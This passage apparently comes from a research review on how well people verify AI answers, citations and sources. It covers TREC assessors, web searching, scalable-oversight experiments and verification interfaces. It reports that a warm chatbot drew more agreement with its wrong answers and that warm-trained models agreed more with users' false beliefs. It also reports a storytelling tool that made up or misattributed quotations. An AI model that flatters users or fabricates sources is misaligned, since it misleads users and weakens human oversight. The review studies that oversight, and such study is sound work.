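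The experiment may make people look a little more resistant to AI verdicts than they are. Participants could either use the verdict or choose "do more research", which took no effort because they never had to do the research. But in an earlier design, the researchers asked the first few volunteers only whether each claim was true. Those volunteers often read the documents and ignored the AI, which suggests that they cared about the evidence. The researchers then changed the question to draw attention back to the AI.

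The AI's stated certainty still influenced people, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty had no connection with whether the AI's verdict was right. Participants used the verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low.

An AI can also suggest answers without choosing one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this by showing people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of people without help when the model's own choice was right, and 5.3 points higher when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

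### Assessors who judge citations

A reader of a cited answer has to decide whether a particular source supports a particular sentence. None of these experiments asked people to do exactly that. The best evidence on this task comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

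*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with OpenAI's GPT-4o. NIST-trained assessors read sentences from the answers of 45 RAG systems, each with the first passage it cited, and labelled the passage as giving full, partial or no support. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

On 22 topics, the assessors labeled 6,742 pairs from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of them. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and their final label matched GPT-4o's for 72% of 4,165 pairs.

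The different topics could account for some of the increase in agreement, since citations on some topics may be easier to judge. The mix of labels does not explain it, because given how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each label, they would have agreed by chance on about 34% of the pairs in the first condition and 35% in the second. Seeing the AI's label probably made the assessors more likely to choose it.

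*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect in a more subjective task, labeling quotations. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the quotations when they worked without AI suggestions, and on 38% when GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement between reviewers can therefore be a sign that they all followed the same suggestion.

TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels apparently still overruled those they thought were badly wrong, but were more willing to accept a label when the choice was close. The most serious disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, made up 5.9% of pairs when assessors started from scratch and 6.3% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The extra agreement when they edited came from less extreme cases, especially those involving partial support.

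When assessors moved towards the AI's labels, they may sometimes have been correcting their own mistakes. Thakur and colleagues asked another person, who had not seen either label, to judge 537 of the disputed pairs. Among pairs that assessors had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Among the edited pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%.

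But the new judge was only one person, and a lenient one, who found full support in half of the disputed pairs, whereas the original assessors had found no support in 47% of them. The new judge and the assessors may have differed in how strictly they applied the labels as much as in how carefully they read. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a single human judgment as the truth. Among the pairs judged from scratch, 44% were disputed, and the new judge rejected the assessor's label in 69% of those disputes. A second person might therefore have disagreed with the first on about 30% of all the pairs judged from scratch, even if they had accepted every label on which the first person and GPT-4o agreed.

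Some of the assessors' mistakes were obvious. One sentence described Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, as age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gave both ages and called the romance age-appropriate, but the assessor chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, although most passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long. Someone checking a full web page has much more text to search for the relevant line.

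Assessors also made the opposite mistake, as when one marked a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that did not support it. The researchers suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. Similarly, a reader who knows that a claim in a cited answer is true may not notice that the source fails to support it.

GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence, confusing related terms like "police" and "security specialists", or sometimes giving partial credit to a passage that only shared a theme with the sentence. It chose "no support" for 18% of the pairs in the first condition, while the assessors chose it for 35%. If the assessors were right about even half the difference, a reviewer who relied on GPT-4o's labels would have missed many irrelevant sources.

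The human and AI labels nevertheless ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, because many individual disagreements cancel out in an average. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that in the following year's test, a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, also ranked systems much as NIST's assessors did but differed from them more on individual topics. This level of agreement is good enough for deciding which system cites its sources best, but averaging does not help a reader who wants to know whether one citation is sound.

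### The case that people can do the job

These results give some support to the view that human checking can work. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a sensitivity of at most 0.15, compared with about 2.0 for Irons and colleagues' participants when they used the full article. This gap suggests that the poor results in Kim's experiment were not due to a general inability to compare an answer with a text. It does not measure the benefit of reading a source, because Kim's questions were deliberately misleading and the linked pages did not always settle them. Retrieved passages also cut the time per answer by 28% without an obvious loss in the number of errors caught.

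However, the CSIRO participants knew that their job was to find errors, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong, so they had good reason to read carefully. They still missed about a quarter of the errors with the whole article available.

In a more realistic experiment, people had to find the answers as well as check them. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people with no relevant professional experience nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, and offered a bonus for correct answers. Participants had a RAG assistant on one side of the screen and the manual on the other. The assistant also displayed the passages it had used. It ran on one of three versions of Meta's Llama, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

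With all three versions of the assistant, people answered significantly more accurately than the assistant did alone (p < 0.001). Having a person involved improved accuracy more for the two smaller models than for the largest. People using the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as those using the 70-billion-parameter one.

This improvement is encouraging, but it may not have come from checking sources. The assistant working alone had one attempt at each question, while people could ask again. Most began by pasting the question into the chat. If that failed, they often split it into smaller questions or gave the assistant more context, sometimes including excerpts they had found in the manual. They reported using only the assistant for 66% of their answers, both the assistant and the manual for 25%, and only the manual for 7%. Even when using only the assistant, some people may have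 read the passages it displayed.

No group worked without the assistant, so the experiment also cannot show whether people did better with it than they would have with the manual alone. It does show that people added to the system's performance, which matters most for human oversight.

Participants still missed some errors. The question with the worst results asked how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle of 360 degrees, although turning around requires only 180. Even when the text explicitly mentioned 360 degrees, participants often failed to notice that it answered a different question. The source was real and on the right subject, and the number in the answer matched it, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error unless participants also thought about what the question meant.

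Participants were also not very good at judging the assistants. People who used the smallest model were significantly less accurate than the others but rated their assistant about as highly. People rated the largest model higher overall than the middle one and considered it more reliable, although they answered about equally well with both.

Using several reviewers can make up for individual mistakes. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with search results and quotations, individual raters were right on about 75% of the sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence. The majority view of several raters was right on 84.5%. Using the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and the majority view elsewhere gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This is strong evidence that people can still improve on an AI fact-checker, but the method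 required about six ratings for each low-confidence sentence and a confidence measure that showed where the AI was likely to be wrong.

Practice may also help. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of the increase could have come from weaker raters dropping out. By then, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

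## When people search the web to check an answer

In most experiments so far, people checked an answer against links or documents that came with it. Someone who doubts an answer can also ignore its sources and search the web. In the main experiments on this, searching did little to help people catch wrong answers and sometimes made them more confident in false ones, even though the AI does not choose what a person finds by searching.

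### Six questions and a free choice of sources

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people from Prolific six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Beside each question, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed an answer with working links. Three of the six answers were wrong, on questions chosen at random for each person. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that searched Google for the question, or use any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

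The researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree or are easy to misread. One question was which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but several sources name Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study. For each question, the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results.

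On any given question, about 62% of participants opened at least one other page, and 72% did so at least once during the task. These rates are far higher than the share of people who opened the supplied links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited, so people who wanted to check an answer almost always ran their own search. The setting probably encouraged checking, since every question had a search button. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

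Even after checking, people's accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. The researchers' regression implies that on a typical question, a typical participant had about a 71% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and a 24% chance when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. No group worked without the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have answered more questions correctly on their own.

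### Who checked

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI pages on all six questions and 63 opened none. Differences between people explained about 90% of the variation that the regression's other factors did not, and differences between questions explained almost none. Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.92).

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's prior trust in chatbots affects checking more than the answer's properties do. Participants with more trust were much less likely to open web pages, somewhat less likely to consult another AI, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. By then, those who had checked every answer had probably found several mistakes, which may have lowered the trust they reported. Low trust may also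 have led people to check, as the researchers believe. The wide differences between people are a more secure finding because they do not depend on the questionnaire.

Participants were also more likely to open web pages if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. The table shows how this belief and other factors affected the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means no effect. Each value is for an increase of one standard deviation in the factor, except for the warm style, which is compared with a neutral one. Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant.

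| Factor | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| Belief that the question is hard for a chatbot | 0.21 | 2.48 |
| Chatbot literacy | (0.86) | 1.51 |
| Warm style | (1.93) | (0.75) |
| Pages of other AI tools visited | 1.70 | (1.12) |
| Non-AI pages visited | (0.87) | (1.08) |

Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the combined analysis. In signal detection terms, trust changed people's threshold for rejecting an answer but did little for their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Believing that a question was hard for a chatbot helped people reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones. The second effect was larger, so the belief slightly lowered their accuracy overall.

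Chatbot literacy is the most promising factor in the table, because it improved accuracy when the chatbot was wrong without significantly reducing it when the chatbot was right. The researchers measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". People with higher literacy did not check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest they were better at judging what they found, but the experiment did not test this. The analysis also left out education, which may explain part of literacy's apparent effect.

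### A warm style

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the subject further. The researchers made its first answers by rewriting the neutral chatbot's first answers, so those answers had the same facts and links.

The warm style had no significant effect on checking, but participants agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.03). For a typical participant, the regression implies that agreement with wrong answers rose from about 34% to about 51%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same size and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth probably made people more agreeable in general, if it had any effect at all. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, possibly because there were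 four options and some participants swapped one wrong answer for another.

Outside the experiment, warmth may also change what a chatbot tells people. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. If both results hold, users of a warm chatbot would see more wrong answers and accept a larger share of them.

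### Why another AI seemed to help and web pages did not

Participants who visited more pages of other AI tools, including Google's AI summaries, gave more correct answers overall. Visits to non-AI pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could be a good strategy, since it can combine many sources with little effort.

Their own follow-up analysis makes this advice doubtful. People who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate (p < 0.001), but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more than usual (p = 0.98). If a second AI corrected people's mistakes, it should have helped on those questions. People who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

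The benefit also appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right. A second AI may have reassured people who would otherwise have dropped a correct answer, which is useful but does not catch errors. The researchers chose questions because AI tools tend to get them wrong, so a second AI could easily have repeated the first one's mistake.

The choice of questions probably also explains much of the disappointing result for web pages. The researchers had taken the wrong answers from the search results, so participants who searched for an answer about mirrors and animals would find pages about elephants. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, in France, as correct, but noted that sources disagree and that Estonia created a legal basis for access in 2000. A conscientious reader could easily settle on 2000, and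 participants did worst on this question. Searching might work much better for questions with a clear answer on most pages.

Yazan and colleagues propose that participants were also anchored to the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and stopped looking once they found one source that agreed. This explanation fits the results, but the extension did not record what people read on a page or why they left it.

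### Twenty minutes of research on each question

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had much more time. It is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. AAAI, a large AI conference, published the paper, and a longer version posted in July 2025 describes the experiments in more detail.

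In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They moved it again after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a final time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI. Participants read in the instructions that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

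Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. The list did not help, as participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it (p = 0.19). If everyone used their full 20 minutes, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without any research would have scored 75%.

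The guidance may have failed partly because it was poor. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But we would expect this pattern if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone's score towards the AI's, raising the scores of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones.

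### How confidence in wrong answers grew

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The published averages make it possible to estimate how far they moved between the first rating and the last. Let R be the average increase in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that participants gave to GPT-4's answer when it was right, and W the same increase when it was wrong. For participants without guidance,

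0.75R − 0.25W = 1.17

R − W = 0.72

The first equation describes the average movement towards the correct answer, and the second describes the difference between right and wrong AI answers. Together they give an R of about 1.98 and a W of about 1.26. Someone who started at 50% would end up about 88% confident in a right AI answer and about 78% confident in a wrong one. The same calculation for participants with guidance gives almost exactly the same W.

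These figures include the effect of reading GPT-4's answer, but participants' confidence in wrong answers rose again while they searched the web. It still rose among a later set of participants offered an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Participants' notes suggest that many became more confident because they found nothing against the AI's answer. One wrote about a wrong answer that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI had to be correct. Another found a legal question too hard to understand and went with the AI because they thought it was usually right.

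This reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A person who finds no contradiction should become slightly more confident, going from 75% to about 79%, and the confidence of a person who finds one should fall to 50%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall from 75% to about 71%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants were not using the evidence as well as they could have.

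Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what people already believe. Participants may instead have overestimated how likely they were to find a contradiction if one existed, an easy mistake in an unfamiliar field. They may also have found misleading pages. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because every participant saw the AI's answer before starting the research.

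### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. People did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

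The researchers propose that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. As an invented example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and a model gets 15 of those 30 right and 55 of the other 70. The model alone scores 70. Together they score 85, even though the person hasn't found any errors by examining the model's answers.

This strategy stops working as models improve. If a newer model gets all 30 of the person's questions right and 60 of the other 70, it scores 90 with or without the person, who still accepts the ten remaining errors. So even when a team outscores its model, the person may not be supervising it, and a test with today's model may reveal little about how well people would oversee a better one.

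The reanalysis does not prove that people behaved this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On those questions, people had little knowledge of their own, yet they still did better with the model than they or the model did alone.

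Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment on subjects that participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each of them four questions from similar fields. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5 but had no access to the web. The model's initial answers were right on three of the four questions. After talking to it for about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55% but below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). The probability they gave to the model's initial answer rose from 53% to 81%.

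Participants did catch some errors. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Those participants were checking the answer, but their method depends on the model contradicting itself, so it would miss an error the model repeated consistently.

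### How a search can mislead

The best evidence that searching itself can increase false beliefs comes from research on news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. In the first, the researchers encouraged a random half of about 3,000 people to search online before judging. This raised the share of false articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The increase was 6.6 to 10.7 points in the other four experiments, one of which took place three to six months after the articles appeared.

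In an experiment where people judged the same article before and after searching the web, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had first called it true switched to calling it false.

Searching often increased belief in true articles too, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. Like trust in chatbots, searching seems to have made people more likely to believe what they were checking, whether or not it was true.

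In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while those that included "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable publishers rarely use the phrase "engineered famine", so searching for it mostly finds pages that repeat the claim.

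A reader who pastes a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine could also get unreliable sites. Anyone who looked up the BBC podcaster's invented hot-dog championship, for example, would probably have found the blog post that had misled Google's AI. But copied wording is only part of the problem. In the news experiment, roughly three quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site used other words. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the search button used the words of the question rather than the chatbot's answer, and web pages still did not improve accuracy.

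Poor search results may matter more than the wording of the search. In the last news experiment, searching increased belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove that the bad results caused the false beliefs. They randomly assigned people to search or not, but people's choice of search words affected the results they saw. People with lower digital literacy, for example, were more likely to search for the headline.

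Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos, and their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. They already doubted the videos before searching, so a tendency to confirm first impressions could explain this result too.

Selective reading is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers would need to know which passages people noticed. Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 comes closest to testing it. A random half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They moved less towards its initial answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001), though not more accurate overall. Having to consider the other side seems to have made them less likely to defer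 to the model. But the analysis of wrong answers was exploratory, and nobody in the experiment could search the web, so whether the same step would help people who do is still untested.

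## Interfaces and warnings meant to help people check

Most readers do not open cited sources, and those who do often miss the relevant passage. Designers have tried to help by putting the evidence next to each claim, marking doubtful text, or warning readers in advance. Several of these designs changed how much people trusted an answer or where they clicked, but few studies of them measured whether people caught more errors.

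### One claim in PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks an answer and its source papers into individual claims and matches them. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the claims in every paragraph of every paper, and the system stores each claim with the most similar sentences as evidence. When a user asks a question, Gemini writes an answer from the papers. Further calls to Gemini then split the answer into claims, select the relevant claims from the papers, and pair those that mean the same thing. The process took about 90 seconds per question.

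The papers in the user study were about missions to Mars. One of them, "Pale Red Dot", proposes a settlement for 36 people in two villages. As an invented example, suppose an answer contains the sentence "Pale Red Dot would house 36 people in two villages". PaperTrail highlights this as a claim, and when the user clicks it, the unrelated parts of the answer turn grey. A panel on the right scrolls to a teal card with the matching claim from the paper and its evidence, so the user can compare the answer with the paper without searching through it. Red cards in the panel list relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

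If the answer had instead said 50 people, the figure in another of the papers, the model should have found no match for that claim, and the correct figure should have appeared on a red card. This works only if the model treats the two figures as different claims. PaperTrail also flags evidence in the answer when its similarity to the evidence in the papers falls below a set level, but that check would probably miss the wrong number because the two sentences are otherwise almost identical.

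The system can also miss claims. In tests on two existing datasets, it found 62% and 88% of the listed claims. The lower figure may be partly due to the dataset, because an older language model wrote its list of claims.

### Less trust but no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared PaperTrail with a simpler interface in which clicking a highlighted sentence showed the original text from the paper. That simpler interface is already more convenient than the bare links in most commercial products. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used both interfaces in random order. With each, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft by Gemini. One draft compared the four papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism.

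| Average result | Source highlights | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

The researchers calculated reliance from how much of the draft people changed:

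reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

They left out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance.

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they edited its draft no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour, and participants' comments suggest some reasons. Over half mentioned the lack of time, including one who said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". One participant called the responses "excruciatingly slow", and another found the interface cluttered on a small laptop.

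These are plausible reasons for not acting on doubt, but the study is weak evidence that people failed to act. Correcting a wrong number changes only one word, so it barely lowers the reliance score. If a draft has 180 words, not counting common ones, someone who corrects five wrong figures still scores 0.97. Someone who rewrites half the draft for style scores much lower, even without checking anything. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so the study does not show whether PaperTrail helped people remove unsupported claims. With 26 participants, it could also easily have missed a change of 0.1 in reliance in either direction.

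Another problem is that PaperTrail annotated the model's answers to questions, not the draft that participants were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, they had to ask a question about it, wait, and then compare the annotated answer with the draft. One participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the responses. Marking the draft itself might have changed participants' editing more.

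It is also unclear whether the lower trust was justified. Participants may have seen real errors, but PaperTrail also shows a red card for every relevant claim an answer omits, and even a good short answer has to omit many. Participants who found PaperTrail harder to use also tended to trust the model less (a correlation of 0.73), so frustration with the interface may have contributed.

### Showing only the sentences the answer needs

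PaperTrail finds evidence by looking for similar claims. BLIP, a tool presented in Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, instead looks for the smallest passage that leads the model to the same answer. The researchers developed it partly for journalists who extract officers' names from police records that can run to 35 pages each.

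Let L be the model, Q the question, T the full text and A the model's answer, so that L(T, Q) = A. A selection of sentences P counts as verifiable provenance if

L(P, Q) = A, or an answer with the same meaning

and it is minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer. BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance, and looks for a small set that reproduces the answer. It then removes sentences until it can remove no more. On five collections of documents, the final passages averaged between 3% and 11% of the full text, and finding them cost little more than answering the question.

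Simpler methods often fail this test. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o which sentences its answer came from, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the collection.

Eight people then judged passages from four documents. On average, they rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from ordinary retrieval. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the others. Without a passage, people typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches.

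These are ratings of usefulness, and the study did not report how many wrong answers people caught. Lin and colleagues also estimate that reviewers would need to read only 3% to 12% of a document, but they calculated this from passage lengths and did not observe anyone reviewing.

A model can give the same answer again from a passage alone even if the passage doesn't support that answer. If the model misread a sentence the first time, it will probably misread it again when given only that sentence. In one police record, BLIP returned a line that named the reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details", and readers could not tell whether that officer had used force. Such a passage is still useful because it shows the reader the words that the model may have misread.

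Contradictions are harder for BLIP to reveal. Suppose a document says bicycles travel free on the Lindow ferry, then mentions a new charge ten pages later. If the model answers "free", BLIP can delete the sentence about the charge without changing the answer, so the minimal passage doesn't show the reader the contradiction. BLIP can return several passages for one answer, but each must reproduce that answer, so the others may omit the charge too.

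### Stating how good an answer is

Other designs give readers information about an answer's quality, so they do not have to work it out from the evidence. Łajewska and Balog, whose crowd workers chose better answers more often when they saw truthful explanations, tested three such designs. Source attribution listed the passages behind an answer, factual grounding linked each statement to a passage, and a coverage notice showed whether the answer dealt with several aspects of the topic or only one.

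Each kind of explanation appeared in 100 comparisons. People switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 comparisons with grounding explanations, 23 with source attribution and 19 with coverage. Chance could easily explain differences of that size, and each kind was also tested on a different set of questions.

Even with explanations, people did not pick the better answer in almost half of the comparisons. Their comments suggest that they often preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical. Others relied on their own knowledge, and some who knew nothing about a topic saw no real difference between the answers. The researchers did not measure what participants knew, so these comments are only suggestive. The explanations were also accurate by design, because the researchers had created the weaker answers themselves, whereas a commercial product would have to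 detect the faults in its answers before it could explain them.

A simple confidence label would be easier for many products to display. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such signals on 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI chatbots. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

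Some participants saw a label, a speech bubble or a percentage that indicated high or low confidence. Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The signal's effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers, so it mainly changed how readily people doubted answers in general.

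After correcting for multiple comparisons, Warren and colleagues found no significant differences in rated accuracy between any of the signal designs, including the control. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment does not show whether low confidence would have led anyone to check. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, about 96% reported verifying answers at least some of the time. But people rarely clicked the sources in AI summaries in Pew's browsing records, which suggests that such reports overstate how often people look at the cited pages.

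### Coloured underlines for professional storytellers

A more specific signal can mark individual quotations. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 film-makers, journalists, game designers and other professionals an AI tool for developing stories about climate change. The tool quoted from 162 research documents, and each quotation had a numbered badge that opened its source.

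In one version, the tool also underlined quotations in green, yellow or red according to how closely their words matched the document. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the source at the right place. The same version included a 3D map of the documents, which few people used. Each participant worked for 20 minutes with each version.

The abstract reports more hovering over citations, more source views and higher trust with the underlines. Hovers per person rose from 3.5 to 21.4, but 95% of these were over the underlines, which the other version did not have. Source views rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 per person, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Views of under 30 seconds rose from 0.35 to 1.31 per person (p = 0.04), which is some evidence that people made more quick checks.

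The colours drew people's attention to the low-confidence underlines. The 18 participants who hovered over both kinds did so an average of 3.2 times per low-confidence underline and 0.9 times per high-confidence one. Checking these was mostly worthwhile, since the researchers reviewed all 84 quotations that the tool had marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source.

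Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale with the storytelling tool, whereas PaperTrail had lowered it. About 94% of the quotations in the storytelling tool were green, while PaperTrail showed people how much each answer had left out. We can't tell from either change in trust whether people got better at judging the answers, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants detected errors.

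### Warnings before the task

According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks under time pressure. Students warned about source summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the mathematics answers.

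Some students told the researchers they already trusted AI to do mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. Chi B. Vu, a co-author, wrote that the warning was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI for certain tasks. This explanation may be right, but a statistically significant result on one task and a non-significant one on another do not prove that the warning worked better on the first. The article gives no sample size or rates of checking, so the size of the difference is unclear. It does not report whether the students who checked more summaries found more errors.

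In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) also found that general education about AI did little for mathematics. They gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce this.

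Rewards and feedback may work better than information alone. Scientific American also describes an experiment at the Wharton School in which people received cash for correct answers and feedback after each item. Both reduced how often people followed faulty AI advice, but neither stopped it.

### Which part of a check each design helps with

An early field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture came closest to measuring whether people's work improved. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes how the firm's business researchers used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The highlighting led to more accurate work without significantly increasing the time it took. Accenture developed the tool itself, which is a reason for some caution.

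| Design | Participants | Step it makes easier | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
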